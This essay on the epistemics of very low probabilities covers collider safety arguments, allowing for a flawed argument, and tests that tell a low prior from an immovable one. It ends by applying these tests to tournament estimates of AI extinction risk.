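A probability derived from a good theory can still be irrelevant to the risk in question. Some critics feared that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Jos Engelen of CERN responded by talking about the chance that a pen falls through a table, which is extremely small but not zero under quantum mechanics. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that no critic had based their case on such a generic quantum possibility. They had asked whether physicists could assume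 that black holes would evaporate harmlessly, and the chance of a pen falling through a table has no bearing on that.

Tiny probabilities also often come from the far tails of a bell curve, where real measurements do not follow it. In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. If the stated uncertainties were right and followed a bell curve, two measurements of the same quantity would differ by more than five times their combined uncertainty about six times in ten million. The actual rate was 2.4% in particle physics, 2.0% in medicine and 12% in comparisons between laboratories. Some causes are hard to anticipate. At one collider, current leaking from electric trains disturbed the magnets for years before anyone found the cause. A physicist who calculates odds of one in a billion from a measurement's error bars should therefore not take those odds at face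 value, though none of this casts doubt on conservation of energy.

### Many alternatives

In a lottery with 100 million tickets and one winner, each ticket has a one in 100 million chance of winning. The same reasoning gave a stranger's name its tiny prior. This reasoning requires no special insight into the future, because when many alternatives share a total probability of 1, most of them must have a low probability.

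The shares need not be equal, though. Well over a hundred million Americans are eligible to be president, but the nominee of a major party has a far better chance than one in a hundred million. The breadth of the claim also matters. A detailed story about how an AI system causes a catastrophe may be extremely improbable because so many other stories are possible. The claim that *some* such story comes true includes the probability of all of them, so the number of possible stories is no reason to think it improbable.

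### A chain of steps

If a claim requires six steps and each has a 10% chance of succeeding given that the earlier ones did, its probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The qualifier "given that the earlier ones did" is easy to forget. Suppose a background condition has a 1% chance of holding, and each step has a 90% chance of succeeding if it holds and about a 9.2% chance if it doesn't. Each step still has a 10% chance on its own, but the chance that all six succeed is about 0.01 × 0.9⁶, or 1 in 190, which is more than 5,000 times the original answer.

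Election forecasters have made this mistake. Ebanks, Katz and King (2023), in *If a Statistical Model Predicts That Common Events Should Occur Only Once*, examined 14,710 district elections to the US Congress. Events that should happen once in 10,000 elections under the standard kind of model happen almost every year. One reason is that the model treats surprises in different districts as independent, when a national swing can affect them all. Another is that its bell curve gives almost no probability to large local shocks. For example, a popular Republican incumbent in a Texas district had regularly won by 35 points or more. In 2006 he resigned after an indictment, too late for his party to replace him on the ballot, and a Democrat won the seat by more than 8 points.

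A chain also gives the probability of only one route to an outcome. If another route to the same outcome needs only two steps, each with a 1% chance, the outcome's probability is at least 1 in 10,000, however long the first chain is.

### The argument itself may be flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make a more general objection to tiny numbers. A report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion gives the probability on the assumption that its reasoning is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the argument. Then

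P(X) = P(X given A sound) × P(A sound) + P(X given A flawed) × P(A flawed)

Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The first term is just under 10⁻⁹ and the second is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, Alexander (2010) similarly separates the confidence a model assigns from the lower confidence a person should have after allowing for errors in the model.

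Ord and colleagues argue that when an argument gives a probability very close to zero, allowing for error in the argument is more likely to raise the estimate than to lower it, because almost any alternative is higher. The possibility of error likewise lowers an estimate very close to 1, so the point applies as much to someone almost certain of catastrophe as to someone almost certain of safety.

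They support the one in a thousand figure with error rates from several fields:

| What people checked | Rate of error |
|---|---|
| Biomedical papers, raw retraction rate | 0.0063% |
| The same, if every journal got the scrutiny of the top ones | 0.1–1% |
| Drug doses in hospitals | about 1–2% |
| Statistical results in samples from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | about 11% |
| Spreadsheets in real use | about 88% |

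These rates don't transfer directly to a careful risk assessment. Most of the statistical errors were slips in rounding or copying, and a spreadsheet can contain an error that doesn't matter. But a paper can also be seriously wrong without anyone retracting it. Ord and colleagues infer from the hospital data that one mistake per thousand simple calculations is not an unreasonable guess.

An argument can fail in its general theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in the calculations. If these have a 99.9%, 99% and 99.5% chance of being adequate, the chance that all three are adequate is 98.4%. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old using a theory that left out heating by radioactive decay, which nobody yet knew about. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7,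 and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

### Colliders and their safety reports

The argument was aimed at particle physics, where such low probabilities had practical consequences. Before Brookhaven's Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in 2000, people asked whether it might produce strangelets, hypothetical particles that could convert the Earth into an exotic form of matter. One influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in it. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times the estimated risk.

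Another team of physicists calculated a limit of 1 in 5,000 under one set of assumptions and called it "a comfortable margin of error", according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009). After the physicist Adrian Kent pointed out problems, they revised the limit to 1 in 50,000 and withdrew their judgement about what was acceptable. Kent argued in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that when the possible loss is this large, even a one in a million chance of error is "far from negligible". Five years after the collider started running, Tegmark and Bostrom showed that its safety case had also ignored the selection effect in the Earth's survival, a problem Kent had missed.

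However, neither correction revealed a greater danger. The second team's limit fell by a factor of ten, and Tegmark and Bostrom's repaired argument gave a risk below one in a trillion per year. Two cases are limited evidence, but they illustrate the best reply to the formula.

### How dangerous is a flawed argument?

A flawed proof of safety leaves a person with whatever credence in catastrophe they would have had without the proof, and that may be tiny too. The worked example depends heavily on assuming that the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand if the argument is flawed. If that chance is one in a million instead, the total is about two in a billion, only double the report's figure.

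A commenter on *Advancing Certainty*, a LessWrong post by komponisto, makes this point with a lottery. Suppose someone calculates that their ticket has a one in 100 million chance of winning, and there is a one in a thousand chance that they calculated wrong. Even if a mistake would make the ticket a hundred times as likely to win, the overall chance rises only from 1 to 1.1 in 100 million.

The post argues that "science has been wrong before" is not enough reason to reject a calculation. Doubt about a model also needs evidence, and people who understand why Kelvin went wrong can avoid repeating his mistake. This is fair, but it works only for kinds of mistake that people already know about. The first collider teams, for example, did not check for the selection effect.

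Ord and colleagues acknowledge that the probability of disaster given a flawed argument is the hardest part to estimate. They do not treat every action as a potential catastrophe. Dropping a pencil, for example, has no plausible mechanism for destroying the world, so not dropping it seems equally likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. They also apply their argument to itself. If there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the remaining 10% still raises the overall estimate to about one in ten million.

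### Why a fixed floor does not work

Turning this advice into a fixed minimum probability, such as 1% for every strange claim, is incoherent when many of the claims exclude one another. A thousand prophecies that each name a different day for the end of the world would have a total probability of at least 1,000%, though at most one can be true. Even with a minimum of one in a million, the tickets in the lottery above would have a total probability of at least 10,000%, when it must be 100%.

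A person can coherently reserve 1% for the possibility that their whole view of a subject is wrong, but they have to divide that 1% among the alternatives. With 10,000 alternatives, the average share is one in a million. A specific alternative can therefore have a very low probability even though the person gives 1% to the broad claim that something they have dismissed is true.

### Whether 0 and 1 are probabilities

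In *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, Yudkowsky proposes excluding 0 and 1 from the probabilities because they are infinite in log-odds, just as mathematicians exclude infinity from the integers. Unlike Lindley, he makes no exception for logic. In *Infinite Certainty*, he says he is not absolutely sure even that 2 + 2 = 4, because he could have hallucinated or misremembered all his evidence for it.

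Ordinary probability calculations, however, need both 0 and 1. The probabilities of rain and no rain must add up to 1, and the probability that one toss lands both heads and tails must be 0. Without them, we could not subtract a claim's probability from 1 to get the probability that it is false, or split a claim into cases and add up their probabilities. Yudkowsky admits that mathematicians would have to rederive theorems that rely on such sums. He replies that no list of a real die's results is complete, because the die might land on its edge or be hit by a meteorite. But adding "anything else" completes the list, and its probabilities again add up to 1.

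His proposal is more convincing as advice for people than as a change to the mathematics. Probability theory can give a tautology a probability of 1 while a person allows some chance that they have misread it. For claims about the world, his proposal is the same as Cromwell's rule.

*Infinite Certainty* also suggests a way to check very high confidence. Someone who is 99.99% sure of a claim should be able to make 10,000 independent statements with equal confidence and be wrong about once. To check a one-in-a-million chance of error this way, they would have to make a statement every 20 seconds, 16 hours a day, for about a year. *Advancing Certainty* objects that this image makes people picture a tired speaker when they should picture a computer running their model of the world. A lottery official could say "this ticket will lose" a million times with hardly an error. But all those statements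 rely on one model, so they would share the same flaw if the draw were rigged. A million statements that each rest on a different argument would test how often such arguments fail, which is the quantity that matters in Ord and colleagues' formula.

### What a very low number stakes

Statisticians often grade forecasts with the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect score is 0, and worse forecasts get more negative scores.

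| Stated probability | Score if the event fails to occur | Score if it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.01005 | −4.6 |
| 0.1% | −0.00100 | −6.9 |
| One in a million | −0.000001 | −13.8 |
| 0 | 0 | −∞ |

A forecaster who says one in a million instead of 1% gains about 0.01 if the event fails to occur and loses about 9.2 if it occurs. If *p* is the true chance, the two forecasts have the same expected score when

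9.2 × *p* = 0.01 × (1 − *p*)

This gives *p* ≈ 0.0011, so the lower number improves the expected score only if the true chance is below about 0.1%. The forecaster has to be right more than 900 times to make up for one miss.

If the true chance is one in a million, a forecast of one in a million has the best expected score, even though 1% is more cautious. Its advantage in score over 1% is small, but the difference between the two probabilities can matter a great deal for decisions, since a precaution worth buying at 1% may be a waste of money at one in a million. The score does penalise choosing the smaller number without the evidence to tell the two apart.

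### Earning an extreme prior

A credence of one in a billion requires both terms of Ord and colleagues' formula to be about that small. For the first term, the source of the low number must fit the case. A record must come from similar conditions and contain enough trials, a law must cover the feared event, and a chain must use conditional probabilities and include the other routes to the same outcome. Justifying a small second term requires either a separate reason to think the event improbable if the main argument fails, or further arguments that would not fail with it.

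The later safety analysis of black holes at the LHC did this better than most. As Ord and colleagues describe it, the analysis first argued that several physical theories predict that such black holes would decay almost at once. If they didn't decay, they would probably keep an electric charge, and those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and revealed the danger long ago. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have already destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument has a 1% chance of failing even when the earlier ones have failed, the chance that all three fail is one in a million, and even then disaster would not be certain. But if a single misunderstanding about gravity would defeat all three, the chance that they all fail is at least as high as the chance of that misunderstanding.

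It also helps if people who want to find a flaw in the argument have looked for one. Kent recommended giving separate teams different roles, a method he said was common in analysing the risks of large disasters. Without a second argument or a separate reason to think the event unlikely, the main argument's chance of error limits how low a credence can go. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, and the person would otherwise consider the event as likely as not, their credence should be no lower than about 1 in 2,000.

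## Tests that separate a low prior from an immovable one

Someone who gives a claim a credence of one in a million may have good grounds for that number, or may just be using it to mean "no". Asking whether evidence could change their mind seldom helps, because nearly everyone says it could. Better tests use what the person expects, what they have said before and what they did when the evidence arrived.

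### Imaginary results

Good (1950), in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, suggested a technique called the device of imaginary results. A person imagines evidence that would leave them at even odds, then works backwards with Bayes' rule:

prior odds = posterior odds / likelihood ratio

At even odds the posterior odds are 1, so the prior odds are 1 divided by the likelihood ratio of the imagined evidence.

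Good's example is a man who may be telepathic and tries to guess digits from 0 to 9. With perfect telepathy he is always right, and by chance he is right one time in ten, so *n* correct guesses in a row have a likelihood ratio of 10ⁿ in favor of telepathy. A person who would think telepathy more likely than not after 20 correct guesses must have started with odds above 10⁻²⁰. If three correct guesses would leave them thinking it unlikely, they started below 10⁻³. Asking about five, ten or fifteen guesses would narrow this range.

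Jaynes used the same game in *Extrasensory perception* to reach his figure of 1 in 10¹⁰. He argued that people can judge plausibility intuitively only when it is fairly close to even odds, so they need to imagine evidence that would bring the claim there. He would still have called the man lucky after four correct guesses, but would have started to take telepathy seriously at about ten. He thought someone could talk him into changing the figure by a factor of ten, or perhaps a thousand, but not much more.

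The same calculation can also check a prior that someone has already stated. Good considers a simpler guessing game with two possible answers, prior odds of 1 in 10¹⁰ for telepathy, and a telepath whose success rate could be anything between 50% and 100%. Twenty correct guesses out of twenty would raise the odds only to about 1 in 100,000. In a run of 10,000 guesses, about 5,370 correct answers would make the odds even. If a person claims this prior but would still attribute 5,500 correct answers to luck, their real prior is lower than they say.

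Held, Matthews and colleagues (2021) apply the idea to real results in *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis*, which describes a way to calculate how sceptical a person would have to be to find a result unconvincing. One example is a pooled analysis of seven trials of corticosteroids in hospital patients with COVID-19, in which the drugs cut the odds of death by about a third. To find that result unconvincing, a person would need to have been 95% sure beforehand that the effect of steroids on the odds of death lay between a 12% cut and a 14% increase. A doctor who rejects the result can then be asked what justified such a narrow range.

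Some statisticians object that working backwards allows cheating, since a person can choose the conclusion they want and then calculate the prior that produces it. Held and colleagues reply that cheating is not inevitable, and Good stressed that Bayes' rule only requires the numbers to be consistent, whichever is chosen first. The person still has to defend the resulting prior. The objection is, however, a reason to ask about imaginary results before the real ones are in.

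### Counting imaginary observations

A low estimate and a stubborn one are different things, and a version of Good's device can separate them. *Synthetic Priors* (2026) describes his principle as treating every prior as the posterior from a hypothetical past experiment. For the unknown rate of some event, a standard kind of prior with an average of μ is equivalent to κ imaginary trials in which the event happened κμ times. After *n* real trials in which it happened *m* times, the new estimate is

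(κμ + *m*) / (κ + *n*)

Suppose two engineers both expect 1% of a new type of valve to fail. One has a prior worth 100 imaginary trials with one failure, and the other has a prior worth 10,000 trials with 100 failures. Then five of the first 20 valves fail. The first engineer's estimate rises to 6/120, or 5%, and the second's to 105/10,020, which is still about 1%. Although they started with the same estimate, 20 valves could change only the first engineer's much. The second engineer may have good reason for such a strong prior, such as long experience with nearly identical valves. If not, it is fair to question why the prior should count as much as 10,000 trials.

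### When no imagined result would be enough

Jaynes said that even 1,000 correct guesses would not convince him of telepathy. Taken literally, this implies prior odds below 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which contradicts the figure he gave. As with Mrs Stewart, his reason was that trickery started out more probable than telepathy and every correct guess would support both equally.

The solution is to change the imaginary situation. *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers* points out that a person can apply the device to any state of knowledge, including one they are not in. Jaynes could suppose he knew for certain that only telepathy or luck could explain correct guesses. Ten correct guesses would then be enough to leave him in doubt, so his original figure does not need to change.

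When a person says that nothing would convince them, the next question should therefore be what result would convince them if they knew that nobody was lying or mistaken. If they can name one, their prior is movable and the obstacle is their distrust of the source, which others can investigate. If they still cannot, they may be treating the claim as impossible, whatever probability they state. Or the claim may be so vague, or so remote from anything observable, that no result would be more probable if it were true than if it were false.

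The device works well for guessing games because chance fixes one of the likelihoods, but it is much harder to use elsewhere. Jaynes set his readers the exercise of finding their own credence that Julius Caesar was a real person. *I need help*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attempts this by imagining that archaeologists had found Caesar's tomb empty. To estimate how probable this would be if he had existed, the post counts two missing bodies among about 350 rulers in two dynasties, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 175 against his existence. It then imagines two reliable Arabian histories of Rome that did not mention him, but its writer could not estimate the likelihoods.

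A commenter also found a problem with the tomb. So many writers report on Caesar that, if he never existed, someone went to great lengths to invent him and might well have supplied a body too. An empty tomb would then be weaker evidence against his existence than the writer thought. Another commenter pointed out that people often neglect how improbable a claim was to begin with, so they may imagine themselves in doubt too early, which makes them look more open to evidence than they are. Someone whose real prior calls for ten correct guesses, but who imagines wavering after six, will infer a prior of 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻¹⁰.

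### Likelihoods stated in advance

I. J. Good thought that a scientific paper presenting evidence for a hypothesis should say how probable its author considered the hypothesis beforehand. He wrote that leaving this out gives "only a superficial appearance of objectivity". In a dispute, it is just as useful for people to state their likelihoods in advance, because otherwise they can decide after each observation that they had expected it all along.

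Suppose the residents of a town disagree about whether a nearby volcano will erupt within ten years. A sceptic puts the chance at 1%. An eruption would settle the matter too late, so the others ask about possible events in the next twelve months. The sceptic fills in the two middle columns of this table.

| Observation | Probability if it will erupt | Probability if it won't | Ratio if it happens | Ratio if it doesn't |
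|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground swells by 10 cm | 40% | 5% | 8 | 0.63 |
| Gas output doubles | 50% | 10% | 5 | 0.56 |
| No tremors all year | 20% | 60% | 0.33 | 2 |

The last two columns follow from the others by arithmetic. The sceptic should move from 1% to about 7.5% if the ground swells, and to about 0.6% if it does not. In each row, one ratio is above 1 and the other is below 1, as conservation of expected evidence requires. The sceptic fails the test if they say that swelling would prove nothing because volcanoes often swell, but also cite a year without swelling as proof of safety.

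People who expect the disaster can fail in the same way. In an essay written soon after GPT-4's release, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith recalls overhearing someone worried about AI say that they would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical ones for comfort. Carlsmith also describes people whose model makes no predictions about what happens before the catastrophe, but who later want credit for predicting some of it.

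A person can pass this test by listing only observations that would be unlikely even if the claim were true. In Carlsmith's example, a scientist who does not believe in God would change her mind if God appeared before her in a tower of flames. But even most believers would not expect this to happen on an ordinary afternoon, so its absence is almost no evidence against God's existence. A volcano sceptic could similarly promise to leave if lava appeared in the main street. The relevant column is the probability of each observation if the claim is *true*. If that probability is very small for everything on the list, the person will probably never see any of it before the eruption, even if they are wrong.

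Some claims have no good early signs, so a person who gives likelihood ratios close to 1 for every observation anyone can suggest may be giving accurate ratios. They should then stop citing such observations in support of their own view.

### Comparing the prior with attainable evidence

Once a person has given a prior and a set of likelihoods, others can check whether the best available evidence could make that person act. Suppose the residents agree that odds of 1 to 20 justify preparing to leave. If swelling and gas were independent signs, their combined likelihood ratio would be 8 × 5 = 40. The sceptic's odds would go from 1 to 99 to 40 to 99, well past the threshold. A neighbour who starts at one in a million but accepts the same likelihoods would get only to 1 in 25,000, so the neighbour's prior is near-dogmatic for this decision.

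The two signs are probably not independent, because rising magma can cause both, and false alarms may also share a cause. If the combined ratio is only 10, the sceptic still passes the threshold, with odds of about 1 to 10, but the neighbour would need a ratio of about 50,000. An obvious next step is to look for a third instrument that measures something else.

The test's result depends on somebody's estimate of what evidence is attainable, and people are bad at foreseeing new instruments. Someone with a low prior can also lower the limit on how far evidence could move them by becoming more suspicious, for instance by claiming that volcanologists would raise the alarm even if no eruption were coming, to protect their funding. They should then say how probable they think this is, so that others can compare it with how often volcanologists have raised false alarms.

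A near-dogmatic prior may also be correct, like a physicist's prior against perpetual motion. If a prior fails this comparison, the next step is to check whether its holder has the kind of support that justifies a very low probability.

### Past conduct

People can easily say what they would do after an imaginary result, but real surprises show whether they meant it. The evidence to collect is what the person said beforehand would change their mind, whether it happened, and their credence before and after. If the ground swells by 10 cm and the volcano sceptic stays at 1%, then either something else offset the evidence or the sceptic never really accepted the likelihood ratio of 8.

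In Carlsmith's essay, an imagined sceptic says they will keep their probability of AI catastrophe below 1% until they see experts worrying. Carlsmith replies that experts are now worrying. If someone set that condition and has neither changed their estimate nor explained why not, this is stronger evidence that their prior is immovable than any answer they could give about imaginary results. Replacing each condition with a stricter one as soon as it is met is similar evidence.

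However, surprise alone does not require anyone to update their credence, because the observation may have been equally improbable whether or not the claim is true. Failing to update counts against someone only when the observation was more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. A person may be surprised by how capable a new AI system is and still think that the argument from capability to danger fails. To judge them fairly, one needs to know what they had already said about that argument.

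Carlsmith uses his own estimates as an example. In a 2021 report he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%. Together these imply a risk of only about 8% if such systems exist, but on reflection he expected to be much more frightened when facing one than an 8% risk would warrant. He soon more than doubled his estimate. He considers whether new evidence could justify the change, but thinks he may simply have been wrong, in which case it is best to say "oops". He warns against keeping a new estimate low just to stay consistent with an old one, and suspects that embarrassment, status and group loyalty do more to stop people changing their minds.

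A large, sudden change therefore doesn't count against someone in this test, even if it shows that their earlier estimate was poor. An unchanged estimate proves little if nothing informative has happened, or if new evidence on one side was offset by evidence on the other. A critic watching for only one kind of news could miss the offsetting evidence.

### Predictable updating

Carlsmith's main argument is that people who expect to see something, and to be more worried once they do, should be more worried now. He noticed that many people became much more worried about AI each time they tried a better model, although they could have predicted that the models would improve.

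His example uses GPT-6, which did not exist when he wrote. Someone thinks it has an 80% chance of being "scary smart". If it is, they would put the probability of doom, his word for an existential catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals, at 50%. If it is not, they would put it at 10%. Their credence today should be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

But when asked today, with GPT-6 still far off, they may feel that a scary smart model would take them only to 20%. That makes their present credence 18%, and it exposes them to a bad bet. Suppose they agree to sell a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom, for $30, if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart. They expect the ticket to be worth $20 in that case, so this looks like a good deal. When the model arrives and their credence jumps to 50%, they have to sell for $30 something they now value at $50. (Carlsmith ignores the difficulty of collecting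 on such a bet.)

This reasoning also implies that a person should never think there is more than a 1 in *x* chance that their credence will rise by a factor of *x*. If someone at 1% thought they had a 20% chance of reaching 10%, that possibility alone would contribute 2 percentage points to their average expected future credence, which has to equal 1%. So they should give at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 10%. The same limit applies to someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe. Their credence in survival is 0.01%, and they should be at least 99% sure that they will never raise it to 1%.

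A person can fail whatever their view of AI. Another of Carlsmith's imagined sceptics keeps their credence in doom below 1 in 1,000 until the argument for it has passed conventional peer review, for example as a paper in *Nature*. If they think such a paper has a 10% chance of appearing and would take them above 1%, their present credence should already be above 0.1 × 1%, or 1 in 1,000. They must either raise it or admit that the paper would persuade them less, or is less likely to appear, than they claimed.

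Carlsmith allows for several exceptions. Someone with a phobia of flying, for example, knows they will overestimate the chance of a crash once on the plane, and they should not adopt that estimate in advance. Deciding whether a future reaction is a bias or an insight takes judgement. Carlsmith tends to trust his future self about AI, because that self will have seen more. He adds that someone who would discount a less frightened future self cannot simply trust a more frightened one.

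Risks that come in stages are another exception. Suppose a boat is heading down a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall in two miles. Any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile down will say so. The passengers can predict that they will probably see no sign and that their risk will then rise to 10%, even though they will probably survive. This breaks no rule of probability, because there is also a 20% chance that the risk will drop to zero. Similarly, the risk of a car accident on a planned trip rises as the departure time approaches without a cancellation, then falls during the drive.

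Someone who thinks that advanced AI will probably arrive, and that it carries a small risk, can therefore expect to become somewhat more worried as it gets closer. But the passengers' risk rises only from 8% to 10%. To justify jumping to 50% when they see no sign, they need further evidence, such as an unexpectedly loud roar ahead. The exception also applies only if nobody can tell a big waterfall from a small one until late in the journey. Carlsmith considers it an open question how much early evidence there will be about AI.

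### When the prior and the data conflict

A prior, together with a model of how the data arise, gives a probability to every possible result before anyone collects the data. In 1980, George Box proposed a formal check that compares the actual result with this forecast. Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, adapted his method to detect cases where the model is adequate but the prior gives little weight to the parameter values that fit the data.

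One example is an event with an unknown rate. The prior is worth 25 imaginary trials in which the event happened five times, so it centres on 20%. In ten simulated trials with a true rate of 90%, the event happened nine times. Under the prior, the chance of nine or more was about 1 in 8,500. Adding the simulated trials to the imaginary ones would still give a new estimate of 14/35, or 40%, which is far from both the prior's 20% and the observed 90%.

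Suppose a person's prior for some quantity is a normal distribution centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. An instrument whose error is also normal, with the same standard deviation, reads 10. Bayes' rule gives equal weight to the prior mean and the reading, so the new estimate is 5. That is five standard deviations from each, so neither the prior nor the instrument gave it any serious support. The person also becomes more confident, because the standard deviation falls from 1 to about 0.7, just as it would have if the instrument had read 0. Gagnon calls this kind of result an "undesirable compromise".

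Evans and Moshonov's check would detect the conflict between the prior and the reading. Before the measurement, the person should have expected a reading within a few standard deviations of the prior mean, where combining the two uncertainties gives a standard deviation of 1.4. The probability of a reading at least as far out as 10 was about 1.5 in a trillion.

O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review fifty years of work on a remedy, which is to use heavy-tailed distributions. These give much more probability to extreme values than a normal distribution does. The Cauchy distribution is a standard example. If the prior is a Cauchy with the same centre and a scale of 1, the estimate after a reading of 10 is about 9.8. The person gives way almost completely to the data because the Cauchy prior gave about a 6% chance to a value at least that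 far from 0, while the normal prior gave it less than 1 in 10²². Both probabilities are above zero, so both priors satisfy Cromwell's rule.

The heavy tail can instead be in the instrument's errors. If the prior is normal but the instrument occasionally makes wild errors, described by the same Cauchy curve, the estimate stays at about 0.2 and the person in effect discards the reading. Jaynes treated the report on Mrs Stewart this way. The result depends on whether the person considers an extreme true value or an extreme error more plausible, and they should decide this before they see the reading.

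Held and colleagues use the same kind of check on the steroid trials, comparing each trial with a prior made from the other six. Six trials agree well with the rest, with tail probabilities between 0.22 and 0.79. The seventh, which had only 29 patients, has a tail probability of 0.05, which suggests mild conflict at most.

A conflict between the prior and the data does not show which is at fault. Evans and Moshonov advise checking the model of the data first, because the test for conflict assumes that the model is correct. They accept that a person who finds a conflict may keep the prior, and note that enough data will eventually outweigh it. *The Measurement of Statistical Evidence as the Basis for Statistical Reasoning* (2019) suggests switching to less informative priors until the conflict disappears, but acknowledges that there is no definitive method. Passing the test can also mean little,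 because a sufficiently vague prior will pass whatever the data are.

### Limits

All of these tests rely on numbers, and people cannot report tiny ones reliably. Carlsmith imagines someone pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato. They say one in 10⁵⁰, then change it to one in 10⁴⁰. By the 1 in *x* limit, such a change should have had at most a one in ten billion chance of happening. But this person has learned nothing and is only guessing at a number, so we can't use the limit to judge their openness to evidence. It is fairer to ask them what they would do, or what result would leave them in doubt. Carlsmith also reports that his own concern about AI varies from day to day. The researcher Katja Grace suggested to him that people may be able to hold only part of the evidence in mind at once, so some changes in a stated credence reflect what the person was thinking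 about at the time.

Both sides can also make unfair demands. A critic may insist that a sceptic name a decisive observation when nobody could make one, and then call the sceptic closed-minded. A sceptic may demand far stronger evidence than their own prior requires. Good noted that a likelihood ratio of 20 is enough to make a hypothesis that starts at 5% more likely than not, but he thought very few scientists would accept a theory based on superstition after a ratio of 1,000. Demanding more evidence for a less probable claim is legitimate, as long as the person sets the amount beforehand and keeps to it.

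Finally, the tests can show that a belief will not respond to evidence, but not that it is false. Jaynes's exercise also includes Achilles. A historian who is nearly certain that Achilles never existed may be right. But if he did exist, probably no Bronze Age record of him survives, so the historian, through no fault of their own, would have no available evidence that could move them very far.

| Test | Movable prior | Immovable prior | How it can mislead |
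|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary results | The person can name a result that would leave them at even odds | No result would do, even with error and deception ruled out | People imagine being in doubt too early |
| Likelihoods in advance | Some likely early sign would count for the claim, and its absence against | Every outcome counts the same way, or the signs named would almost never appear | There may be no early signs |
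| Attainable evidence | The best obtainable evidence could change a decision | It could not | The low prior may be well founded |
| Past conduct | The person moved when the claim predicted events better than its negation did | They did not move and gave no reason | The surprise may have been equally likely either way |
| Predictable updating | The average of their expected future credences equals their present one | They expect to be much more worried but keep the same number | Phobias, and risks that come in stages |
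| Prior-data conflict | They weaken the prior or find a separate fault in the data | They keep the prior without looking for a fault | A vague prior conflicts with nothing |

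## Near-zero estimates of AI risk put to the test

People who dismiss the idea that AI will wipe out humanity may be rejecting a particular story of how it would happen, or denying that it will happen by 2030. Others put the chance by 2100 below 1%, or consider it virtually impossible. Only the last two are extreme scepticism about AI risk, which means a credence near zero that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The same person may have a well-founded view about one of these claims and a view about another that no evidence could change.

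### The superforecasters' estimate

The best-documented low estimates come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The participants included AI experts and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting political and economic events. They spent months forecasting threats to humanity and trying to persuade one another, and could earn money for doing well. The organisers could not reward a correct forecast of extinction after the event, so they rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts.

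| Chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) report these figures in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They consider the tournament the best exercise of its kind, though they distrust all such numbers.

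A credence of 0.4% is low, but ordinary evidence could move it. To reach 10%, the odds have to rise from 0.004/0.996 to 0.1/0.9, which takes a likelihood ratio of about 28. Someone who starts at one in a million needs a ratio of about 110,000.

| Starting credence | Ratio needed to reach 10% | Bits | Observations with a ratio of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 0.4% | 28 | 4.8 | 3 |
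| One in a million | 110,000 | 16.8 | 9 |

The last two rows differ more sharply once we account for the limit on how much evidence a single source can provide. A source can supply a ratio of 28 only if its chance of raising the alarm regardless of the truth is below about 1 in 28. A good team of investigators might achieve that. No team could plausibly have a chance of error below 1 in 110,000, so the person at one in a million would need several sources that could not all fail together.

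The median superforecaster's prior is not near-dogmatic for most decisions either. A 0.38% chance that AI kills eight billion people amounts to about 30 million expected deaths, which would justify many precautions without further evidence.

A credence of one in a million is much harder to defend. None of the usual arguments for such a low number fits AI well. There is no long record of machines more capable than people, no physical law prevents such machines from doing harm, and a chain of improbable steps would cover only one route to catastrophe. Suppose a sceptic allows a 1% chance that their whole view of AI is mistaken, and would put the risk at 5% if it were. Those numbers alone imply a credence of 0.05%, which is 500 times higher than one in a million. Unless the sceptic has several arguments that would not fail together, as the physicists had for black holes, a credence of one in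 a million fails the test. The superforecasters' median is easier to defend, because a 4% chance of being badly wrong, combined with a 10% risk in that case, is enough to produce it.

### What would change the sceptics' minds

"Few minds were changed" during the tournament, according to its own report. Stubbornness on both sides could explain this, but so could a lack of new evidence. The participants mostly exchanged arguments that the others could have heard before, and hardly anything happened in those months that was much more probable on one view than on the other.

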